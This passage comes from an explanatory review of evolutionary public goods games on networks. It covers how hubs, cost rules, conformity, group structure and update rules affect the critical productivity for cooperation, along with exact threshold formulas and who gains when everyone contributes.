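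Clustering helps cooperators on scale-free networks, as it does on lattices under death-birth updating. Santos compared the usual scale-free networks, which have little clustering, with ones grown by a different method that gives a clustering coefficient of about 0.7. On the clustered networks, cooperation began at lower productivities under both cost rules, and cooperators took over faster. Santos attributes this to cooperators interacting more with one another and less with defectors. The double-star calculations don't include the effect of clustering because a double star has no triangles.

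### Favouring hubs

If cooperation depends on successful hubs, it should increase when hubs that cooperate can contribute less or earn more. Researchers have tested this by tying contributions or payoffs to degree.

Cao, Du and Rong (2010), in *The evolutionary public goods game on scale-free networks with heterogeneous investment*, made a cooperator's investment proportional to k^β, scaled to average 1 across all players. On a star with four leaves, the hub invests 2.5 and each leaf 0.63 when β = 1, while the hub invests 0.29 and each leaf 1.18 when β = −1. Negative values of β greatly increased cooperation, and positive values greatly reduced it. This fits the difference between the cost rules, since cost per game also makes well-connected cooperators contribute more.

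A cooperator can also vary its contribution from pool to pool. In the model of Huang and colleagues, each cooperator divides one unit among its pools in proportion to (pool size)^α. The division is equal at α = 0 and favours small pools when α is negative. On the four-leaf star, a leaf gains from contributing only if r exceeds 2.41 at α = −1, 2.86 at α = 0 and 3.5 at α = 1. In simulations with α between −2 and 1, cooperation was higher at lower values of α, where cooperators put more of their unit into small pools.

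In *The public goods game on scale-free networks with heterogeneous investment*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) also let cooperators invest more in large or in small groups. Favouring small groups again worked best at low productivity, but at higher productivity cooperation was highest when cooperators invested equally in all groups.

Another approach is to give hubs more of the output. In *Promotion of cooperation induced by nonuniform payoff allocation in spatial public goods* (2010), each player's share is proportional to k^α, and cooperation was highest at a particular value of α. Perc and colleagues summarise work on such rules as showing that cooperation thrives when the best-connected players get the largest shares. With α = 1 and cost per individual on the four-leaf star, the hub receives half of its own pool's output and four fifths of each leaf's. Its self-interest threshold falls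 from 2.27 to 1.35, while a leaf's rises from 2.86 to 6.15. The rule gives the hub a stronger reason to cooperate but the leaves a weaker one, which may be why cooperation peaks at a particular α.

Hubs can also gain influence without any change in payoffs. Perc and colleagues describe a model in which players more often choose well-connected neighbours as candidates to copy. Cooperation was highest when the chance of choosing a neighbour was proportional to its degree.

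These results suggest that asking the best-connected members of a group to contribute the most may undermine cooperation, because it makes the most visible cooperators look less successful. This applies only where people copy high earners without allowing for their position in the network. The results also don't show whether the resulting division of contributions and benefits is fair.

Favouring hubs when rewarding cooperation doesn't always work best. *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments* (Chen and Perc, 2014) gave each group on a scale-free network a budget proportional to its size for rewarding its cooperators. At low productivity (r = 1) and with a medium-sized budget, equal rewards produced the most cooperation. When rewards went mainly to hubs, the hubs cooperated, but cooperators with few neighbours earned less than defectors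 with few neighbours. At r = 2, favouring hubs worked best, and cooperation spread from the hubs to the whole network.

### Averaged payoffs and the cost of contacts

The argument so far depends on players comparing accumulated payoffs. If they compare averaged payoffs instead, belonging to many pools does not by itself make a hub look successful.

On a star with 99 leaves and a cost per game, a lone cooperating hub has a higher accumulated payoff than its leaves when r exceeds 2.04, but a higher averaged payoff only when r exceeds 4.16. If all the leaves copy the hub, its averaged payoff is no higher than theirs. Chen and Perc note that averaging can have important negative consequences for cooperation on networks with unequal degrees.

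Santos defends accumulating payoffs by arguing that averaging them treats all players as equivalent, when the reason for studying such networks is that some people interact more than others.

Whether payoffs are accumulated or averaged can also change whether hubs should be fined more or less heavily than others. In Chen and Perc's study of budgets for fining defectors, heavier fines for hubs produced the most cooperation when payoffs were accumulated and productivity was high enough. With averaged payoffs at r = 3, lighter fines for hubs worked better over a narrow range of budgets. Cooperators with few neighbours could then have the highest payoffs, and cooperation spread from them towards the hubs. Fines aimed at hubs left most defectors unpunished, because most defectors had few neighbours.

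Contacts may also have a cost of their own. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, found that hubs lose their advantage in games between pairs when players pay for each contact. At 0.1 per neighbour, a hub with 99 neighbours pays 9.9 and a leaf pays 0.1, whatever strategies they use. Only cooperators pay the cost per game, so a defecting hub in the 2008 model takes part in 100 pools for free. This is hard to justify if taking part requires time or attention.

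### Longer runs

Manfredi and colleagues repeated the cost-per-game simulations with up to ten million generations. They again used 1,000 players, an average degree of 4 and half cooperators at the start, and the copying rule was similar. They used rings, scale-free networks and small-world networks made by moving 5% of a ring's links. For each whole number r from 1 to 5, they ran 300 simulations, 30 on each of ten networks. A run ended early if all players had the same strategy or the level of cooperation stopped changing.

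| Productivity | Ring | Small-world | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | all defect | all defect | all defect |
| 3 | some runs end in total defection, others in high cooperation | nearly all defect | some runs end in total defection, others in high cooperation |
| 4 or 5 | most cooperate, a few defectors remain | most cooperate | all cooperate |

They conclude that the lead of scale-free networks over rings tends to disappear in longer runs. In the 2008 results, cooperators on rings did not survive at r = 3, but here they often did. Scale-free networks kept one advantage, since cooperators on them could eliminate the last defectors. On a ring at r = 4, a defector surrounded by cooperators earns 16, while its nearest neighbours earn 11.8 and the next ones 12.6, so it never copies any of them.

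Testing only whole-number values of r makes this comparison coarse. The 2008 thresholds were r = 2.5 on scale-free networks and r = 3.5 on rings, so r = 3 was the only tested value between them. If longer runs lowered the ring's threshold to just under 3, the scale-free threshold could still be almost 0.5 lower.

More importantly, Manfredi and colleagues did not test cost per individual, the rule under which scale-free networks had a much larger advantage over rings in the 2008 simulations. Their finding that cooperators on rings die out at r = 2 applies to both cost rules, because changing the rule on a ring multiplies every payoff by the same number, and the copying rule cancels that factor by dividing by the largest possible payoff difference. With cost per individual, cooperators on scale-free networks survived from about r = 1.25 in the 2008 simulations. The advantage of these networks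 would disappear only if cooperation on them also collapsed in longer runs.

### Conformity

The main purpose of Manfredi and colleagues was to study conformity, the tendency to do what most people nearby do. In their model, player i gives weight aᵢ to payoffs and 1 − aᵢ to local custom. It copies neighbour j with probability

aᵢ × (payoff part) + (1 − aᵢ) × (fraction of i's neighbourhood that uses j's strategy).

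The payoff part is the usual copying probability, which is zero if j earns less. Each player has its own weight, which stays fixed throughout a run. The researchers drew the weights from three distributions, with averages of 0.91 (mostly payoffs), 0.5 and 0.09 (mostly conformity).

Conformity makes a hub's strategy unstable. Without conformity, a hub almost never copies a neighbour with few links, because that neighbour earns much less. But suppose a cooperating hub gives equal weight to payoffs and conformity, and 60% of its neighbourhood defects. If it compares itself with a defector that earns much less, it still copies the defector with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

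On scale-free networks with an average weight of 0.5, cooperation at r = 3 was well below its level without conformity, and it recovered fully only at r = 5. Every run ended with either all players cooperating or all defecting. When conformity dominated, productivity had little effect on the outcome. Cooperation averaged about 50% at every r from 3 upwards, and some runs ended in cooperation even at r = 1 or 2.

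On rings, even a small amount of conformity eliminated the isolated defectors at r = 4 and above, since everyone around them cooperated. On small-world networks, conformity hardly changed the average level of cooperation.

The effect on hubs may depend on who conforms. Manfredi and colleagues cite earlier work on pair games, which found that conformity did less harm when well-connected players were less inclined to conform. People with many contacts may care less about any one group's habits, but they could also be under more pressure to fit in.

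### Groups that are not neighbourhoods

All these simulations treat each neighbourhood as a pool, although real groups seldom form this way. Peña and Rochat point out that the number of papers per scientist follows a power law, with a few scientists writing very many, while the distribution of authors per paper falls off much faster. If every neighbourhood were a pool, the two distributions would have to be identical.

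Modellers can instead specify the groups directly. A bipartite graph has one set of nodes for players and another for groups, and links each player to the groups they belong to. A hypergraph records the same information by letting one link join any number of players. With either, shares depend on group size, not on anyone's degree.

Suppose a scientist writes three papers, each with three different co-authors who write nothing else. Each real group has four members, so everyone's self-interest threshold is 4. In a network that links co-authors, the scientist is a hub with nine neighbours. If each person and their neighbours form a pool, the scientist's pool contains ten people who never all worked together, and the threshold rises to 4.26 for the scientist and 4.71 for the co-authors.

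Perc and colleagues review simulations that used data from a real scientific collaboration network. Under both cost rules, cooperation was higher when the simulations used the actual groups than when they used groups rebuilt from links between authors. Simulations that ignore the actual groups can therefore underestimate cooperation.

Separating groups from links also weakens the effect of hubs. *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* compared populations with the same group structure, one with a few players in very many groups and one with memberships spread more evenly. According to Perc and colleagues, group structure determined how much cooperation evolved, and the advantage of a scale-free distribution of contacts was much harder to get.

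One reason is that hubs lose access to the small pools of poorly connected neighbours. When groups are of equal size, a hub gets back the same amount per unit contributed as everyone else. It can still collect payoffs from many groups, so it may keep some of its advantage.

Overlap between groups is another reason. When neighbourhoods are pools, two linked players always share at least two of them, one centred on each player, whereas two people who work together on a single project share only one group. Perc and colleagues report that Peña and Rochat varied group sizes, memberships and overlap separately and found that overlap was a key driver of cooperation. Neighbourhood pools overlap heavily, especially on scale-free networks, so part of the cooperation that researchers attributed to hubs may come from overlap.

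The neighbourhood model also restricts whom players copy. Peña and Rochat found that cooperation on scale-free networks fell when players could copy any of their pool-mates. The fall was largest when players chose among their pool-mates with equal probability, smaller when they favoured those with whom they shared more pools, and smallest when sharing a small pool counted for more than sharing a large one.

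## Exact thresholds for any network

The formulas so far for the critical productivity, r*, apply only when everyone has the same degree, and the results for networks with hubs come from simulations. Wang and Su showed how to calculate r* for any network from a list of its links. Their theory covers the overlapping-pools rule with a cost per game, under weak selection. In the main version, players compare averaged payoffs.

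The 1/N criterion behind r* assumes that a single cooperator starts at a random position, and the position matters when players differ in degree. If payoffs have no effect, a strategy that starts with one player takes over with probability proportional to that player's degree, under both pairwise comparison and death-birth updating. On the four-leaf star, this probability is 1/2 for the hub and 1/8 for each leaf, so the average over the five players is 1/5, or 1/N.

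### Coalescence times

Suppose that payoffs have no effect on imitation. Each player copied its strategy from a neighbour, which had copied it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Tracing these copies back in time gives a line of ancestors that is a random walk on the network. The lines of any two players i and j eventually meet at a common ancestor, from which both got their strategy. The average time this takes is their coalescence time, τᵢⱼ.

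At each step, one of the two lines moves to a random neighbour, and each line is equally likely to be the one that moves. This gives a linear equation for every pair of players:

τᵢⱼ = 1 + ½ × (average of τₗⱼ over i's neighbours l) + ½ × (average of τᵢₗ over j's neighbours l),

with τᵢᵢ = 0. The 1 counts the current step, and the two averages give the time still to go after i's line or j's line has moved. A network of 100 players has 4,950 pairs, so there are 4,950 equations to solve.

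Two players with a short coalescence time probably have the same strategy. While both strategies are still present, the probability that i cooperates and j defects is proportional to their coalescence time τᵢⱼ. Weak selection hardly changes these probabilities, so we only need to check whether cooperators in such a population earn more, on average, than the defectors they compete with.

### The formula for r*

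Consider a player i and a competitor j. Another member m of one of i's pools is more likely to share i's strategy than j's if m's line meets i's line sooner, which means that τⱼₘ is larger than τᵢₘ. Wang and Su's second quantity, Υᵢⱼ, adds up this advantage. One can write it as

Υᵢⱼ = the average, over the pools i belongs to, of the mean of (τⱼₘ − τᵢₘ) over each pool's members m.

The members include i itself, whose own contribution always counts in its favour. The critical productivity is then

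r* = Σ aᵢⱼτᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢⱼΥᵢⱼ, with both sums over all pairs of players in both orders.

The numerator represents the cost of cooperating, and the denominator represents what cooperators get back from their pools beyond what their competitors get. The weight aᵢⱼ depends on how often i and j compete. Under pairwise comparison, it is 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. Under death-birth updating, two players compete when a shared neighbour dies, and each shared neighbour of degree k adds 1/k to the weight.

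The whole calculation has four steps:

1. List each player's neighbours and pools, and work out the weights aᵢⱼ for the chosen update rule.
2. Solve the linear equations for the coalescence times.
3. Use them to calculate Υᵢⱼ for every competing pair.
4. Add up the weighted values of τ and Υ, and divide the first sum by the second.

If the second sum is zero or negative, no productivity is high enough. For accumulated payoffs, the coalescence times stay the same, and each term in both sums is multiplied by kᵢ + 1.

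Wang and Su also derived a version for birth-death updating, in which a player reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness and its strategy replaces that of a random neighbour. They ran between a million and a billion simulations of each case to check the theory. The thresholds were still accurate at a selection strength of 0.1 but deviated modestly from the simulated results at 0.25.

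### The star

A star has only two coalescence times, one between the hub and a leaf and one between two leaves. With four leaves, the equations are

- hub and leaf: τ = 1 + ⅜ × (leaf and leaf)
- leaf and leaf: τ = 1 + (hub and leaf)

and the solutions are 2.2 and 3.2.

Under death-birth updating, only leaves compete with one another, because the hub is their common neighbour. In a leaf's own pool, the leaf contributes 3.2 to the advantage and the hub contributes nothing, so the mean over the two members is 1.6. In the hub's pool, the leaf's 3.2 cancels its competitor's −3.2, so the mean is zero. Averaging over both pools gives Υ = 0.8, so r* = 3.2/0.8 = 4.

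The result is the same for any number of leaves, and Wang and Su explain it without coalescence times. When a leaf dies, it can only take the hub's strategy. When the hub dies, the leaves compete for its place. All leaves receive the same amount from the hub's pool and from the hub's contributions, so these amounts don't affect the competition. A cooperating leaf contributes two units, one to each pool, and gets back r/2 from its own pool. It therefore beats a defecting leaf when r exceeds 4, which is the number of pools it contributes to (2) times the number of players in its own pool (2). This argument does not need weak selection.

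Under pairwise comparison, the hub and a leaf compare payoffs directly, and the threshold depends on the number of leaves:

r* = 4(3n − 1)(n + 1)/(3n² − 2n − 1).

| Leaves | Death-birth | Pairwise comparison, averaged payoffs | Pairwise comparison, accumulated payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5.64 | 3.21 |
| 99 | 4 | 4.05 | 1.56 |
| Very many | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |

In the donation game, the usual game between pairs, a cooperator gives up c so that a neighbour gains b. Cooperation never succeeds on a star in this game. All leaves receive the same benefit from the hub, but a cooperating leaf gives up c and gets nothing back, so defecting leaves always do better. In the public goods game, the leaf's own pool returns part of its contribution.

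With averaged payoffs, concentrating the links on one hub makes cooperation harder. A large star has an average degree of about 2, the same as a large ring where everyone has two neighbours. The ring's threshold r* is 1.8 under death-birth updating and 3 under pairwise comparison, while the star's is 4 under both. Wang and Su nevertheless describe stars as particularly good for cooperation, partly because r* stays at 4 as the star grows, whereas on regular networks it rises with group size.

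### Joined stars

Linking the hubs of several stars lowers the threshold. If m hubs are all linked to one another and each has a very large number of leaves, the thresholds with averaged payoffs are

- pairwise comparison: r* = 4m/(2m − 1)
- death-birth: r* = (12m − 4)/(9m − 7)

With accumulated payoffs, the threshold under pairwise comparison is (4m − 1)/(3m − 1). Under death-birth updating, it falls to 1 once there are two hubs.

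| Hubs | Pairwise comparison, averaged | Pairwise comparison, accumulated | Death-birth, averaged | Death-birth, accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1.4 | 1.82 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.38 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Very many | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1 |

A threshold below 1 would not be useful, since contributions destroy value when r is less than 1. The threshold is probably this low because the hubs compete with each other, which cannot happen on a single star. Leaves copy their own hub, so each star tends to have a single strategy. A hub whose leaves all cooperate earns about r − 1 in each of its many small pools, while a hub whose leaves all defect earns almost nothing. Once r exceeds 1, the cooperating hub has a much larger accumulated payoff and is likely to take over the other hub's place when it becomes vacant.

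The stars must be large for this to work. For two hubs with accumulated payoffs under death-birth updating, Wang and Su's formula gives a threshold of 1.54 with nine leaves per hub and 1.07 with 99. Joining large stars does not help under birth-death updating, where the threshold stays at 4 with averaged payoffs and at 2 with accumulated ones.

### Random networks of 100 players

To see how general features of a network affect r*, Wang and Su calculated it for 260,000 randomly generated networks of 100 players. They averaged over 1,000 networks for each setting.

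On random networks, r* rose with the average degree, as on regular networks.

On small-world networks, moving more of the ring's links lowered the clustering and raised r*. As on regular networks, the effect was substantial only under death-birth updating, and it reversed under pairwise comparison with accumulated payoffs.

A network that Wang and Su call a ceiling fan shows the same difference between update rules. Its hub is linked to many pairs of players, and each pair is also linked to each other, forming a triangle with the hub. For a very large fan with averaged payoffs, r* is 3.38 under death-birth updating and 5.25 under pairwise comparison, compared with 4 for a large star under both rules. The triangles lower the threshold under death-birth updating, but the pools are also larger than on a star, which raises the threshold under pairwise comparison.

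Wang and Su varied how strongly newcomers preferred well-connected players in scale-free networks. Each newcomer linked to two existing players, chosen with a probability proportional to k^γ, so a higher γ produced larger hubs. As γ rose, r* first fell slightly and then increased under both pairwise comparison and death-birth updating, but the initial fall did not appear under birth-death updating. They caution that γ also changes other features, including clustering, so the initial fall may not be due to unequal degrees.

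The table compares example networks under pairwise comparison with averaged payoffs. The values for equal degrees come from the regular-network formula, and the scale-free networks have γ = 2.

| 100 players | r*, average degree about 4 | r*, average degree about 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same degree | 5.21 | 9.79 |
| Random | 5.59 | 10.31 |
| Scale-free | 5.75 | 11.59 |

The scale-free networks have the highest thresholds even though they have slightly fewer links than the others.

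*Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* reached a similar conclusion for death-birth updating with averaged payoffs. It uses an approximation that ignores correlations between neighbours' strategies, which gives simpler formulas than the exact theory. When tested with a million simulations per network, the approximation was usually within 5% of the correct result. When all ties were equally strong, more unequal degrees raised the threshold in both the donation game and the public goods game. The public goods comparison used only scale-free networks with the same average degree, to limit the influence of clustering.

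The simulations in which hubs greatly helped cooperation used accumulated payoffs and strong selection, and half the players cooperated at the start. The exact theory assumes weak selection and a single initial cooperator, so neither study necessarily contradicts those simulations.

### Every network of up to eight players

Wang and Su calculated r* and the critical ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, in the donation game for all 12,111 different connected networks of three to eight players. The table gives the results for averaged payoffs.

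| Share of the 12,111 networks | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game, r* up to 30 | 98.64% | 99.12% | 99.06% |
| Public goods game, r* above 30 | 1.31% | 0.83% | 0.89% |
| Donation game, critical b/c up to 30 | 0% | 31.65% | 0% |
| Donation game, cooperation never favoured | 100% | 51.52% | 100% |

In the public goods game, cooperation can succeed on all networks except the six complete ones. The results were nearly the same with accumulated payoffs. Wang and Su conclude that public goods games have a fundamental advantage over games between pairs, because they allow cooperation on almost every network and under every update rule.

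However, the cut-off of 30 is very generous. No pool in these networks has more than eight members, so every player gains from its own contribution once r exceeds 8. A network with r* = 25 still counts as favourable, even though self-interested players would start contributing at a third of that productivity or less.

The donation game has no comparable range. Han and colleagues give the conversion for a public goods game between two players:

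r = 2(b/c)/(b/c + 1).

When b/c is 4, r is 1.6, and when b/c is 30, r is 1.94. However large b/c becomes, r stays below 2, the value at which a contributor to a pool of two gets their full contribution back. The donation game is therefore always a dilemma, whereas the public goods game stops being one at high r. This may explain much of the difference between the two games in the survey.

The ranking of the 11,117 networks with eight players has a similar problem. The best networks all had few links, and the worst were the complete network and one very similar to it. No connected network has fewer links than a star, and only 22 others with eight players have as few. Yet the star is in the top 0.97% under pairwise comparison and the top 7.11% under death-birth updating, so roughly 100 and nearly 800 networks, respectively, have a lower r*. Most of these have more links than the star. The star's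 r* under pairwise comparison is 4.85, while a leaf gains from contributing when r is above 3.2 and the hub when r is above 2.21.

### Four real networks

Wang and Su then applied the theory to four networks from field data. One records alliances among 16 tribes in the highlands of New Guinea, and another records which classmates 29 Australian seventh-graders preferred to work with. The other two are a food web of 69 groups of organisms in the Florida Everglades and a network of physical contacts among 17 barn swallows. The ranges below cover three update rules, each with averaged and accumulated payoffs.

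| Network | r* divided by average degree | Lowest critical b/c divided by average degree |
|---|---|---|
| Tribes | 1.83 to 2.33 | 23.26 |
| Classmates | 1.44 to 2.13 | 12.28 |
| Everglades food web | 1.37 to 2.03 | 17.44 |
| Barn swallows | 1.58 to 2.24 | 8.94 |

In the donation game, some combinations of rules never favoured cooperation on these networks, and the others required very large benefits. The tribes have 7.25 neighbours on average, so a donation would have to be worth at least 169 times its cost. The thresholds for the public goods game are much lower and vary less between rules. Wang and Su suggest that group interactions could therefore help explain cooperation in real populations. This explanation is least convincing for the food web, because its links show which organisms eat which rather than which ones share a public good.

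Whether these values of r* are low depends on how large r must be for contributors to get back what they put in. The required r differs between players, but averaging over all contributed units gives a simple threshold. In a pool with k + 1 members, each member gets back r/(k + 1) of its own unit, which adds up to r for the whole pool. The N pools therefore return rN to the contributors of N(average degree + 1) units. On average, a unit returns more than one unit to its contributor when r exceeds the average neighbourhood size, which is the average degree + 1.

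For the tribes, the average neighbourhood has 8.25 members, while r* ranges from 13.3 to 16.9. The upper end exceeds the number of tribes, so at that value a tribe would gain by contributing even to a pool shared by all of them. Much of the gap between r* and neighbourhood size is due to the small population. Even on a regular network of 16 players with seven neighbours each, r* under pairwise comparison is 15.

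Wang and Su acknowledge that all four networks have higher thresholds than regular networks with the same average degree, and that network structure alone cannot fully explain cooperation in these populations. They expect thresholds to be high in a model that leaves out memory, social norms, punishment and reward.

### When contributing already pays

On the four-leaf star, the hub gains from contributing to its pools when r exceeds 2.27, and a leaf gains when r exceeds 2.86. But imitation favours cooperation only when r exceeds 4 under death-birth updating, and 5.64 under pairwise comparison with averaged payoffs. When r is between 2.86 and 4, self-interested players would all contribute, while players who imitate others tend towards defection.

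This is because imitators respond to relative payoffs. At r = 3.5, a leaf that contributes a total of 2 to its two pools gets back 2.45, a gain of 0.45. But its contribution to the hub's pool also gives every other leaf 0.7, so the contributor falls 0.25 behind the leaves it competes with.

On a star of any size, a leaf's self-interest threshold is 4(n + 1)/(n + 3), which is always below 4. Under death-birth updating, a star therefore favours cooperation only at productivities where every player already gains from contributing.

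Wang and Su anticipate this objection. They call the return on a player's own contribution self-reciprocity and argue that it cannot produce cooperation by itself. Their example is the complete network, where imitation never favours cooperation, even when r exceeds N and every player would earn more by contributing. Every Υᵢⱼ in the formula for r* is zero for this network. Imitators can benefit from their own contributions only if the network separates them into different groups, so that a cooperator receives something its competitors do not.

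This reply is correct, and it explains why r* can be much higher than the self-interest threshold. But separate groups do not require a fixed network. In a well-mixed population with randomly drawn groups, imitators also start to cooperate once r exceeds the group size. And where r* is above everyone's self-interest threshold, imitators on the network only reach an outcome that self-interested players would have reached at a lower productivity. Wang and Su note that evolution can hinder cooperation that rational individuals would choose.

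In other cases, imitation favours cooperation even though contributing is costly. The table compares r* with the self-interest thresholds for large networks.

| Network | Update rule and payoffs | r* | Contributing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | death-birth | 3.57 | 5 |
| Square lattice | pairwise comparison | 5 | 5 |
| Star | death-birth | 4 | 2 (hub), 4 (leaf) |
| Star | pairwise comparison, accumulated | 1.5 | 2 (hub), 4 (leaf) |
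| Two joined stars | death-birth, averaged | 1.82 | 2 (hub), 4 (leaf) |
| Two joined stars | death-birth, accumulated | 1 | 2 (hub), 4 (leaf) |
| Two joined stars | pairwise comparison, averaged | 2.67 | 2 (hub), 4 (leaf) |
| Ceiling fan | death-birth, averaged | 3.38 | 3 (hub), 4.5 (others) |

Death-birth updating favours cooperation on the square lattice at productivities where every contributor loses. The same is true of death-birth updating on joined stars, and of pairwise comparison with accumulated payoffs on large single stars. In the last two rows, r* lies between the two self-interest thresholds, so only the hubs gain from contributing.

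*Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* tested how common such cases are. It counts a network as favourable only if r* is below the average neighbourhood size. Of nearly 30,000 random networks of 100 players, 42% met this standard under death-birth updating. In the donation game, which is a dilemma at any ratio of benefit to cost, 79% of the networks favoured cooperation at some ratio, however high. With the stricter limit on r*, the public goods game no longer has an advantage over games between pairs.

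The proportion rose to 76% when the strength of each tie was inversely proportional to the product of the two players' degrees. This makes a tie between two players with two neighbours each 625 times as strong as a tie between two players with 50 each. Stronger ties mean larger contributions and shares, and make players more likely to copy each other. These weights lowered the threshold on all 13 real networks in the study. On scale-free networks, they reversed the effect of unequal degrees, so that networks with larger hubs had lower thresholds. In simulations, cooperation arose most easily between neighbours who both had few links, and whose ties these weights strengthened.

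## Who gains when everyone contributes

When r is above the critical productivity r*, contributing tends to spread by imitation, but this doesn't guarantee that the players gain in total, or that each of them gains, compared with nobody contributing. In a single group where everyone contributes, each player gains r − 1, so the total and every individual payoff are positive when r is above 1. On a network where returns are divided by degree, the total can rise while some players lose, and contributing can spread even though the players together put in more than they get back.

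McAvoy and colleagues studied who gains when everyone contributes, using three types of good that give the producer no share of the benefit. An ff-good has a fixed total benefit b and a fixed total cost c. A pp-good has a benefit b and a cost c for each neighbour. A pf-good has a benefit b for each neighbour but a fixed total cost c.

| Good | A producer with k neighbours changes the total by | If everyone produces, a player with k neighbours earns | Production by everyone raises the total when |
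|---|---|---|---|
| ff | b − c | b × (sum of 1/kⱼ over its neighbours) − c | b > c |
| pp | k(b − c) | k(b − c) | b > c |
| pf | kb − c | kb − c | b > c/(average degree) |

For pp- and pf-goods, a player's payoff depends only on its own degree. For ff-goods, it depends on the neighbours' degrees, and a player does best with many neighbours who have nobody else to give to.

### Why costs do not decide whether a threshold exists

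The critical benefit-to-cost ratio is the value of b/c above which selection favours producers. It depends on the same coalescence times τᵢⱼ and competition weights aᵢⱼ as Wang and Su's formula for r*. Let Bₗᵢ be the benefit that player l gives player i when it produces, and Cᵢ the total cost to i of producing. Under weak selection, producers are at an advantage when

Σ aᵢⱼ Σₗ Bₗᵢ(τⱼₗ − τᵢₗ) > Σ aᵢⱼ τᵢⱼ Cᵢ,

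where the outer sums run over all pairs of players in both orders. McAvoy (2026), in *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time*, gives an equivalent condition for death-birth updating.

The left side is what producers receive from others beyond what their competitors receive. The right side is the producers' cost, which is always positive. If the left side is positive, it grows in proportion to b and eventually exceeds the right side, however high the costs, but if it is zero or negative, no value of b is large enough for it to do so. Changing how costs are distributed therefore changes the value of the critical ratio but not whether one exists.

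*Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations* (2025) points out that when costs are proportional to the number of recipients, well-connected players bear so much of the cost that they struggle to spread cooperation.

### The star

No ff-good can succeed on a star under death-birth updating, because a leaf that produces always earns c less than one that does not. The same is true in the donation game.

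Under pairwise comparison, the hub competes with its own leaves, which tend to share its strategy because they can copy only the hub. A producing hub therefore often has producing leaves, and each of them gives the hub the full benefit b because it has no other neighbour. The hub loses c only once, so it can earn a large payoff even when b is smaller than c. A non-producing hub tends to have non-producing leaves and earns little.

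With accumulated payoffs and n leaves, the critical ratio for ff-goods is

2n(3n − 1)/((n + 1)(n² − 4n + 1)),

provided that n is at least 4. The ratio is 17.6 with four leaves, 0.86 with ten and 0.06 with 99. For large stars it is close to 6/n, so it falls towards zero as the star grows.

Suppose a star has 99 leaves, c = 1 and b = 0.5. Selection favours producers, since b is far above the threshold of 0.06. If everyone produces, the hub receives 49.5 and nets 48.5, while each leaf receives about 0.005 and loses 0.995. The total payoff is −50. If nobody produced, everyone would get zero, and the 99 leaves would be better off.

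### The rich club

McAvoy and colleagues call a network a rich club if it has a core of well-connected players linked to each other and an outer ring of poorly connected ones. In the version here, each of the m core players is linked to every other core player and to n outer players of its own. This is the same shape as the joined stars that Wang and Su analysed, with the core players as hubs and the outer players as leaves.

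Links between hubs let production spread under death-birth updating too. In one example, two linked hubs have five leaves each, with c = 1 and b = 0.9. One hub and its leaves produce, and the other hub and its leaves do not.

- If the non-producing hub dies, its leaves and the producing hub compete for the place. The leaves earn 0 and the producing hub earns 5 × 0.9 − 1 = 3.5.
- If the producing hub dies, its leaves and the non-producing hub compete. The leaves earn 0.9/6 − 1 = −0.85 and the non-producing hub earns 0.9/6 = 0.15, a lead of 1.

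Under weak selection, a competitor's extra chance of taking the place is proportional to its lead. The producing hub is therefore more likely to replace the other hub than to be replaced by it. Once it does, the leaves there gradually become producers too.

Non-producing leaves still have an advantage of c over producing leaves with the same hub, and they sometimes win the hub's place. The critical ratio takes this into account. For two hubs with n leaves each, it is

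(10n² + 17n + 5)/(n(2n² + 5n + 5)).

The table compares this with the star and with pp-goods, all with accumulated payoffs.

| Leaves per hub | Star, ff-good, pairwise comparison | Star, pp-good, pairwise comparison | Two hubs, ff-good, death-birth | Two hubs, pp-good, death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.6 | none | 1.02 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 3.89 | none | 0.85 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 7.78 | 0.46 | 1.62 |
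| 99 | 0.06 | 3.21 | 0.05 | 1.07 |

Five leaves per hub are enough to bring the ratio for ff-goods below 1. With m hubs and a large number n of leaves on each, the ratio is approximately (3m − 1)/((m − 1)n). For 100 leaves per hub, this is 0.05 with two hubs and 0.04 with three.

### Three different thresholds

On the network of two hubs with five leaves each, producers of ff-goods have an advantage when b/c is above 0.85, production raises the total payoff when b/c is above 1, and the leaves gain when b/c is above 6. The next table gives the payoffs when all 12 players produce and c = 1.

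| b | Does selection favour producers? | Each hub | Each leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | no | 3.13 | −0.87 | −2.4 |
| 0.9 | yes | 3.65 | −0.85 | −1.2 |
| 2 | yes | 9.33 | −0.67 | 12 |
| 7 | yes | 35.17 | 0.17 | 72 |

At b = 2, the hubs gain 18.67 in total and the leaves lose 6.67, for a net gain of 12. In general, with n hubs and m leaves on each, a leaf receives b/(n + m − 1) and pays c. Whenever b lies between c and (n + m − 1)c, the leaves therefore lose and the hubs gain more than the network as a whole. With two hubs and 99 leaves on each, the leaves lose unless the benefit is at least 100 times the cost.

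At b = 2, the hubs could compensate the leaves for their losses. If they paid each leaf 0.67, the leaves would break even and each hub would keep 6. At b = 0.9, no transfer can make everyone better off, because production lowers the players' total payoff.

A self-interested player would never produce an ff-good, because the producer gets no share of it. Ten of the 12 players would therefore be better off if everyone were self-interested than if everyone imitated, even at b = 2, where imitation raises the total payoff. A leaf that stopped producing would save c and lose nothing immediately, but leaves update their strategy by copying their hub, which is doing well.

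### Proportional goods

If b is no larger than c, producers of a pp-good have no advantage under any update rule that rewards higher payoffs. A producer with k neighbours receives at most kb and pays kc, so it never earns more than zero, while a non-producer pays nothing and never earns less than zero. The critical ratio, where there is one, is therefore above 1. McAvoy and colleagues found that producers of pp-goods succeed only when they increase total wealth, which also means that even the poorest player ends with a positive payoff.

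A hub with 99 neighbours still earns 99 times as much as a leaf, but the leaf earns b − c, which is positive whenever selection favours producers. At a given b, pp-goods are harder to establish than ff-goods on the rich club, but they don't leave anyone worse off once everyone produces them.

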